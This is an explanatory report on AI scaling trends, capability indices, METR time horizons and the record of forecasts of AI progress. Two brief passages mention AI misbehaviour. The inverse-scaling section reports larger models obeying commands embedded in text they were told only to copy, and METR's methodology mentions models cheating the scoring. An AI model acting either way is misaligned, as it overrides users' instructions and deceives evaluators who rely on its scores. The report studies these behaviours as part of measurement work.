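Results also depended on how the models were tested. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used different network designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the held-out text could reverse which of two training collections seemed better. A developer who checks a trend in its own set-up may do much better than 39 percent, but an outsider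 reading published scores usually can't make that check.

Researchers have since found ways to forecast more of these curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the histories of many public models to predict how scores tend to develop. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped formula. But its forecasts use a model's scores from earlier in training, an advantage it doesn't have before training starts.

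*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses the flat part of the curve. A small model that can't solve a problem alone may solve it when given part of the solution. In the 20-step example, this is like starting the model at step 15, where even a weak model sometimes finishes. The method measures accuracy with different amounts of help, fits one formula relating accuracy to compute and help, and then sets the help to zero to predict how a larger model will do unaided.

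Another approach is to forecast the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this upper boundary on six benchmarks, using about 7,000 models and training checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. They fitted the boundary to earlier generations of models and checked what share of later models fell below it. On four benchmarks, that share was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. In mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept moving up, so developers were getting better results from the same pretraining compute. More pretraining text alone can't explain that improvement.

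All these methods work best when the training text stays similar. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design. When a developer changes the text, for example by adding computer code, the relation between loss and skill may no longer hold. Commercial developers change their text often, so a forecaster cannot reliably predict the next model's abilities from its loss alone.

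### When larger models did worse

On some tasks, scores fell as models grew or were trained on more text, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all of the lowest rank. Many entries did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in practice.

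One winning task asked the model to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", since they had learned the proverb better. Another task, called hindsight neglect, asked whether a bet had been a good decision. The prompt first gave ten examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then asked about a bad bet that won or a good bet that lost. Small models guessed, while larger ones learned from the examples to judge a bet by whether it won, and so answered wrongly.

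The contest also tested the effect of training data directly, using models that Anthropic supplied from 15 points in training, between 34 million and 400 billion tokens. On hindsight neglect and two other tasks, accuracy fell with more tokens at every model size. On several others, large models first improved and then got worse. More data made these models better at predicting text, but the most predictable continuation was the wrong answer, so their accuracy fell.

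Many of the trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks and rose throughout on one, while the other four still showed inverse scaling. With one worked example in the prompt, scores on three of those four also fell and then rose, and scores on the fourth were flat.

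Wei, Kim and colleagues suspect that each task contains an easier one that leads to the wrong answer. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easier task and scores worse than chance, while a large model can do the intended task. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits hindsight neglect well.

The table shows the six contest tasks for which GPT-4 results are available.

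| Task | What the model had to do | PaLM as size grew | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, whatever the outcome | Fell, then rose | 100% correct |
| Modus tollens | Recognise a valid logical argument | Fell, then rose | Nearly perfect |
| Repetitive algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Rose | Nearly perfect |
| Into the unknown | Choose new information over a restatement | Fell | Good |
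| Pattern match suppression | Break a repeated pattern when asked | Fell | Mixed |
| Memo trap | Change the end of a familiar phrase | Fell, then rose slightly | Worse than chance |

By 2023, larger models had reversed eight of the eleven trends, seven on PaLM and one, "into the unknown", on GPT-4. But some reversals were slight, and in four of PaLM's six recoveries the largest model still did worse than a small one. McKenzie and colleagues were also unsure whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as earlier OpenAI models, so its gains may have had causes other than scale.

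One exception was a task in which models had to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Models improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, then got worse as they became capable enough to obey the commands.

Newer models still show some inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of each benchmark. The pattern held in four model families, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but selecting problems because larger models failed on them exaggerates the effect. Limiting answer length could reverse the ranking, so at least some of these failures came from how the models answered rather than from missing knowledge. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which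 accuracy fell when models reasoned for longer.

### How a regular process can surprise an expert

The contest shows that a trend in small models can reverse in larger ones. Even when trends don't reverse, a forecaster who knows the scaling law exactly can still be badly wrong about the scores.

Suppose she sees only the first two scores for the 20-step problems in the earlier table, 0.004 and 1 percent. She extends that line and expects about 2 percent from the next model, but it scores 12 percent, and the two models after it score 36 and 60 percent. She concludes that progress is much faster than she thought. She then adds the latest gain of 24 points for each further tenfold increase in compute, which gives 84 and then 108 percent, but the models score 78 and 88 percent. Her forecasts were too low at first and too high later, although the error per step halved from each model to the next.

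An expert could therefore have been astonished by the systems of 2022 even if their loss had fallen exactly as predicted. That astonishment would show that the systems had reached the steep part of the performance curve on some tasks people care about, but not that learning had sped up.

The 100-step problems show why the surprises may continue. Almost none are solved until the 20-step score is past its fastest rise, and then the 100-step score goes from 8 to 28 to 53 percent. Someone who switches to a harder test whenever the old one nears its ceiling will see one rapid climb after another, each starting near zero.

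## Deployed systems: how fast they improved and how much of it came from data

A single benchmark is a poor record of several years of progress, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later models score near the maximum on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids this problem by putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, avoids it by tracking how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete.

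### One scale from many benchmarks

The ECI draws on more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. No model has taken all of them, so Epoch AI can't simply average the scores. Its method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. If some pupils sat both papers, their results show how much harder one was, and the examiners can then compare pupils who sat only one. The calculation assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

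score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A program fits all these values together so that the curves match the published results as closely as possible. The table uses invented benchmarks with s set to 0.2.

| Model's capability | Score on an easy benchmark (D = 120) | Score on a hard benchmark (D = 150) |
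|---|---|---|
| 110 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 130 | 88% | 2% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.995% | 98% |

Together, the two benchmarks place all four models, though the easy one hardly separates the last two and the hard one hardly separates the first two. The units are arbitrary. As Globaia explains, Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. In this example, every 10 points multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by about 7.4. A straight line on the index therefore means that the odds multiply by the same factor over each equal period, and "linear progress" here is partly a result of how the scale is built.

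The table lists some of the models that set records. The scores down to Claude Fable 5 come from the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, and the last two come from its later announcements.

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | fixed |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed |
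| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | |

Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. GPT-4 scores 122 in the edition Globaia charted in November 2026 and 125.8 in another. Scores rose about 41 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, over three and a half years.

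Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The earlier rate uses data going back to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. A later analysis separated out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Since then the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability.

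The newest scores are above that trend. A line fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026 gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that interval, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe its score as higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has matched it. Two models released within weeks of each other are too few to establish a new rate.

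Epoch AI also tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting different curves to part of each measure's record and checking which best predicted the rest. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. These three are not fully independent, because they all rely heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check. Developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so progress on work that is harder to score may have sped up less.

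### How long a task a model can finish

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it in four steps.

1. It assembles over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.
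3. It gives the model the same tasks, now six times each, along with a program that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

Suppose a model succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by 0.55. It then succeeds on about 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 35 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is only about 24 minutes, so someone who needs reliable work should expect it only on tasks much shorter than two hours. The curve also doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

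| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2019 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

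The values for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's January 2026 figures. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Task length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 35 months, which is almost eight doublings, or one about every four and a half months. Epoch AI dates a 40 percent acceleration in this series to October 2024, half a year after the acceleration it found in its own index.

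METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and very long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. Suppose a model succeeds on 70 percent of eight-hour tasks, the longest that are well measured. The estimate then depends on how steeply success falls for longer tasks. If each doubling in length multiplied the odds of success by 0.45, the horizon would be about 17 hours. If it multiplied them by 0.61, the same results would give a horizon of about 26 hours. METR last added a model to its page in May 2026, so its series can't yet be used to check the jump in the ECI that autumn.

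A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can take over 12 hours of an employee's job. METR's professionals lacked an employee's background on each task, so they probably took longer than an employee would. Models did worse on messier tasks in METR's original paper. In later work, their measured performance fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic scores. The trend in other fields looks similar, but the absolute lengths of the horizons are very different.

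### Taking the inputs apart

Developers changed at least five things over these years: the training text, the number of parameters, the training algorithms, the amount of reinforcement learning, and the inference compute used for each answer. Training compute, which is often listed as a sixth, depends in pretraining on the number of tokens, so crediting one share of progress to compute and another to data counts some of the data twice.

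In a few pairs of models, one input changed much more than the others. The ECI scores below come from Epoch AI, and the token counts come from the developers.

| Earlier model | Later model | Main change | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Llama 2-70B | 1.4 to 2 trillion tokens | 3.9 |
| Llama 2-70B | Llama 3-70B | 2 to 15 trillion tokens | 9.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 7 to 18 trillion tokens | 3.7 |
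| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | Training to reason at length | 5.7 |

Model size hardly changed in the first three pairs. From the first Llama model to the third, Meta increased the training text nearly elevenfold and the score rose by about 13 points. In the third pair, the gain works out to about 9 points per tenfold increase. Across these pairs, scores rose by roughly 10 points per tenfold increase in text, but this figure overstates the effect of quantity because Meta and Alibaba also improved their filtering and post-training. The estimate is also uncertain, since the 90 percent intervals of the two Qwen models in the third row overlap heavily.

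DeepSeek's V3 and R1 give the cleanest comparison. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and started from the same pretrained network, so extra web text can't explain the difference between them. Their intervals don't overlap. Based on the summary above, getting the same gain by adding text would have taken four to five times as much text.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model instead of another large pretraining run. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher, just over five months later. This is strong evidence against the idea that progress needs ever more training compute, but weaker evidence about data, because a smaller model can be trained on more text with the same compute, and OpenAI published neither number.

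### Better algorithms, and how much better

An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same loss with less compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how fast this efficiency had improved, using results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The interval matters a great deal over five years:

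| Halving time | Efficiency gain over five years |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 20-fold |
| 8 months | 180-fold |
| 5 months | 4,100-fold |

Even so, they attributed 60 to 95 percent of the fall in loss to greater compute and the rest to algorithms. If developers had split the compute equally between parameters and text, as the Chinchilla rule advises, about half of compute's contribution would be due to text. That puts data at roughly 30 to 48 percent of the improvement in loss up to 2023. This estimate is crude because developers before 2022 mostly enlarged their models and kept the amount of text about the same.

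Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned the meaning of Ho's efficiency estimate, which implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models and measured the loss in efficiency, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and they judged that innovations they hadn't tested would add less than another tenfold. They accounted for most of the rest, bringing the total to about 6,900-fold, only by including improvements that help more as models grow. The largest was the switch from an older network design to the transformer. Such an algorithm helps a company with thousands of times the compute much more than it helps a small laboratory, so dividing credit between the algorithm and the scale is partly arbitrary.

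Data poses a similar difficulty. A study of efficiency counts Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher as a better algorithm, because loss fell while compute stayed about the same. Someone studying training sets would call it the effect of more data. Both descriptions are accurate, so adding their shares would count the same gain twice. Better filtering of web pages causes the same confusion, because it improves the training text but is usually counted as an algorithmic gain.

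Prices are a rough check on efficiency in more recent years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices, so this is only indirect evidence about algorithms.

### Is it training or longer reasoning?

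Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that recent gains owe more to inference than most people realise. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at a fixed length of answer, and it can also teach the model to make good use of much longer answers. Ord compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on several benchmarks and concluded that most of the improvement came with the longer answers.

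He also used the charts OpenAI published with o1. By his reading, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised a mathematics score about as much as a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning did. If this is right, somebody has to pay for the gains from extra reasoning every time the model answers, whereas developers paid for earlier gains once, during training.

ECI scores partly support him. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI built to answer quickly, scores 143.6, while GPT-5.5 scores 158.7. But Instant, a 2026 model, is about 6 points above GPT-4.5 and slightly above o1, a late-2024 model that reasoned at length, so the gains since o1 can't all come from longer reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said how similar the Instant and standard networks are, and part of the 15-point gap may come from differences between them.

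OpenAI's "Pro" versions are a narrower test, because they spend more computation on each answer than the standard versions do.

| Standard model | Its score | Pro version's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

More computation seems to add only a little once a model already reasons at length. The difference grows from row to row, which may mean that newer models use the extra computation better, but each difference is within the margin of error.

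The main objection to Ord's division is that the two effects depend on each other, so the gain can't be split between them. Telling an untrained model to write ten times as much usually doesn't help, because it wanders or repeats its mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes the extra length useful, and the extra length makes reinforcement learning more effective. The cost argument is also weaker if prices keep falling, since reasoning that is expensive this year may be cheap in two years. Ord could reply that developers will spend the savings on even longer reasoning, as they have so far.

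None of this gives pretraining text a larger role, because reinforcement learning and inference both raise scores without new text from the web, whichever of the two deserves the credit.

### AI's own contribution

By 2026 AI was also speeding up the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, staff interviews and scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio of the two rates as 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

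METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of it to AI, and Globaia reports that METR's rough guess was 80 percent. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with it, but the company's models didn't improve anywhere near 12 times as fast.

The size of the speedup depends on which models are counted. METR's ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are added to the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate, though he thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. One unusually large training run could produce such a jump without a lasting change of pace.

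AI assistance can contribute only by improving the other inputs. Claude might speed up research by finding a better training method, or by improving the data through filtering text or writing problems for reinforcement learning. METR might know which of these happened, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

### Why outsiders can't settle it

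Commercial developers almost never raise one input while holding the rest constant. They are trying to build the best model, so they raise several together, and this makes it hard to separate the inputs' effects statistically. Their announcements seldom help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed.

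Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. It is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. If more companies published these figures, outsiders could follow pretraining separately from what comes after it, although they still couldn't tell whether training data, model size or algorithms had lowered the loss.

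The scores have two weaknesses. First, test questions can leak into the training text. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source programs. The bugs and their fixes are public, so a developer who collects web pages for training may also collect the answers. On Globaia's chart, the best score rose from 31 to 83 percent. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

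Leakage is a particular problem for the data claim, because a developer who adds text also makes leaks more likely and can mistake memorisation for learning. The same audit also found an error that lowers scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59 percent of them had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. METR keeps many of its tasks private, so its time horizons are better protected from leakage than scores on a public benchmark.

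Second, a model's score can depend a lot on how it is tested. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the program that presents the puzzles and passes on the model's moves. With a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions, it scored 99.9 percent, the figure in OpenAI's announcement. Both scores are accurate, but someone who compared an old model's score on the first harness with a new model's score on the second would mistake the harness's 37-point effect for progress in the models.

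Smaller changes in set-up are common. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR slightly modified its tool program for o1 and o1-preview, the models at which the trend seems to bend. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the January 2026 version. It can even be unclear which model produced a result. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed about 8 percent of the tasks in one index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These effects are too small to create a rise of 40 or 50 ECI points, but some are as large as the differences between neighbouring models, and claims about the latest acceleration are based on those differences.

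### How much to credit to more text

Epoch AI's two trend lines allow a first estimate of how much pretraining contributed. The fitted frontier rose by about 39 points between March 2023 and June 2026. If models without long reasoning had kept improving at their old rate of 6 points a year, the rise would have been about 21 points. Pretraining and its refinements might therefore have produced roughly half of the gain on their own, and data is only one part of that half. The estimate assumes that the old rate would have lasted, which nobody can check because developers stopped building their best models without long reasoning.

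The Llama and Qwen pairs give a second estimate of how much of the improvement came from data. Training sets have grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.7 a year, depending on the list. At 10 points for each tenfold increase, that growth would add about 4 to 6 ECI points a year. This is at least half of the frontier's rate of 8 points a year before April 2024, but only a quarter to two-fifths of the 15 points a year since. Over the five years to November 2026, it is between a third and a half of the total gain.

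Both estimates are probably too high. The 10-point figure includes improvements in filtering and later training, and the best-known developers may have enlarged their text more slowly since 2024 than before. A more reasonable guess is that growth in pretraining text produced a quarter to a third of the five-year gain. A share above half would be hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek comparison or the break in September 2024. The share would be larger, perhaps a majority, if "data" included the millions of scored attempts that models learn from in reinforcement learning, but developers haven't published enough to estimate their contribution.

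Metz linked Hinton's change of mind to systems built with much more data. That account therefore fits the period Hinton had just watched better than the one that followed. A forecast of AI progress based only on the growth of training text would have been roughly right until early 2024, but about 20 to 30 points too low by late 2026.

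## Scored forecasts and surveys: were the gains underestimated?

Forecasts are most useful for testing whether progress was faster than expected if they give probabilities for a range of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster puts a 50 percent chance on next year's best score exceeding 40 and a 5 percent chance on its exceeding 60. A score of 45 would be unremarkable, but 70 would be a bad miss. One bad miss can be bad luck, but over many questions about half the results should land above her median estimate. If nearly all of them do, she is underestimating progress.

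### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had built, consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Computer science students scored between 40 and 90 percent on it. MMLU consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The other two benchmarks tested whether systems could recognize actions in short videos and classify small pictures altered to fool a network.

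| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |
| Actions in videos | | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered pictures | | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Both language results fell in the far tails of the forecasts. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20 percent on MATH. They did not expect a score above 50 percent until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

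The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model trained further on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Google announced it on the day the questions closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasts would have been slightly too high. The forecasters' mistake was to assign almost no probability to the kind of jump that multi-step problems can produce, even though scores on an older language test had risen from 7 to 49 percent within a year of its release.

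The MMLU miss doesn't depend on a single day, because Chinchilla, with its much larger training set, had already scored 67.5 percent in March 2022. Extra data therefore contributed to both misses, though Minerva also gained from better ways of using the model, such as taking a majority vote over many attempts.

Hypermind limited how wide a range the forecasters could enter, which made some of them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later thought his range would have had perhaps a 40 percent chance of including the MMLU result without the limit. He thought the MATH result, 50.3 percent, would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a MATH forecast using a tool without this limit. The score reached in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile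 of the group's forecast for 2026.

Specialists probably did no better than the crowd. Steinhardt had thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were too high, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. No other researchers seem to have registered predictions, so the evidence about what specialists expected in 2021 is mostly anecdotal.

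### Better forecasts a year later

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4 percent, at the 66th. The crowd at Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, even though they had an extra month of information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes more generally that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters (people selected for accurate forecasts on general questions) still underestimated progress.

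That lesson depends on two benchmarks and a few researchers who chose to take part. Steinhardt suggested a further explanation, that the experts he had thought badly wrong in the first year had only been talking informally, whereas those in the second had given careful numbers with some reward for accuracy. If Steinhardt is right, a scientist's remark about what he used to expect may be a poor guide to the probabilities he would have given if asked at the time.

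In his published reasoning, Steinhardt had calculated the gains from larger models while holding the amount of training data constant. He later called this an oversight, because developers usually increase both. Even a specialist in forecasting language models had left out the input that Metz's account of Hinton emphasises. His totals were still about right, partly because more of the other improvements on his list happened than he had expected.

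Extra mathematical text can't explain the second jump on MATH. A version of GPT-4 set the new record after further training on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, far fewer than Minerva had used. It started from a stronger general model and had been trained to write solutions step by step.

The contest rules also affected how surprising the result looked. Another version of the same system scored about 10 points higher but didn't count because it was trained on data the rules excluded. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 with a tool for running calculations reached 84.3 percent, but the rules excluded that result too because the human test-takers had no calculators. Such rules can make forecasters miss by 10 or 15 points even when their view of progress is sound.

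### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related developments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts reverse these numbers.

Participants went through four stages over four months, ending on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

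By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
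| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four questions. If the questions had been independent and the forecasts unbiased, this would happen by chance about once in 16 times. But a single advance in language models can raise all four results, so the questions were not independent, and the evidence is closer to one or two large surprises than to four. The domain experts' forecasts were clearly better, but the experts still gave the olympiad result less than a 10% chance.

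The superforecasters' first MATH forecasts went out of date especially quickly. They gave a 5 percent chance of a score above 55 percent in 2024, and Minerva reached 50 percent around the time they submitted their forecasts. They raised their forecasts in later stages. The AI experts' final median forecast for 2024 was 80 percent, and the actual score was higher.

The institute also compared forecasters with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

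The comparison covers all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so it offers only limited support for Hinton's advice to project the recent past forwards. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, the no-change rule would have predicted about 50 percent for 2024 and missed by more than the experts' median did. The published summary doesn't report how trend extrapolation did on the AI questions alone, so it doesn't show whether people should have trusted the trend there.

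The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The participants therefore did not underestimate technology in general. In both fields the domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture. Some of their advantage on AI may come from enthusiasm for their own subject rather than knowledge of it.

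The two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. People with better short-term scores didn't lean towards any particular view of the long-term risks, so the results can't show whose forecasts for later decades deserve more trust.

Participants also predicted inputs to AI, including training costs. According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, although the experts had started much higher and lowered their estimates during the discussion. Nobody can score this forecast until 2030, but Planned Obsolescence considered it a massive underestimate and expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. A forecaster who underestimates training budgets will underestimate AI progress even with a perfect scaling law.

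### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most of the 421 respondents were fairly new to the field. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines. If people generally expected too little progress, this group should have underestimated it less than most.

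Epoch AI published the comparison of the forecasts with the outcomes. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, the starting program scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The last column gives the share of forecasters' 80 percent ranges that contained the outcome. That share should be about 80 percent if the forecasters judged their uncertainty well.

| Question | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
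|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
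| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome upward from 66.3 percent after publishing its analysis, so the share of ranges for that benchmark may be out of date.

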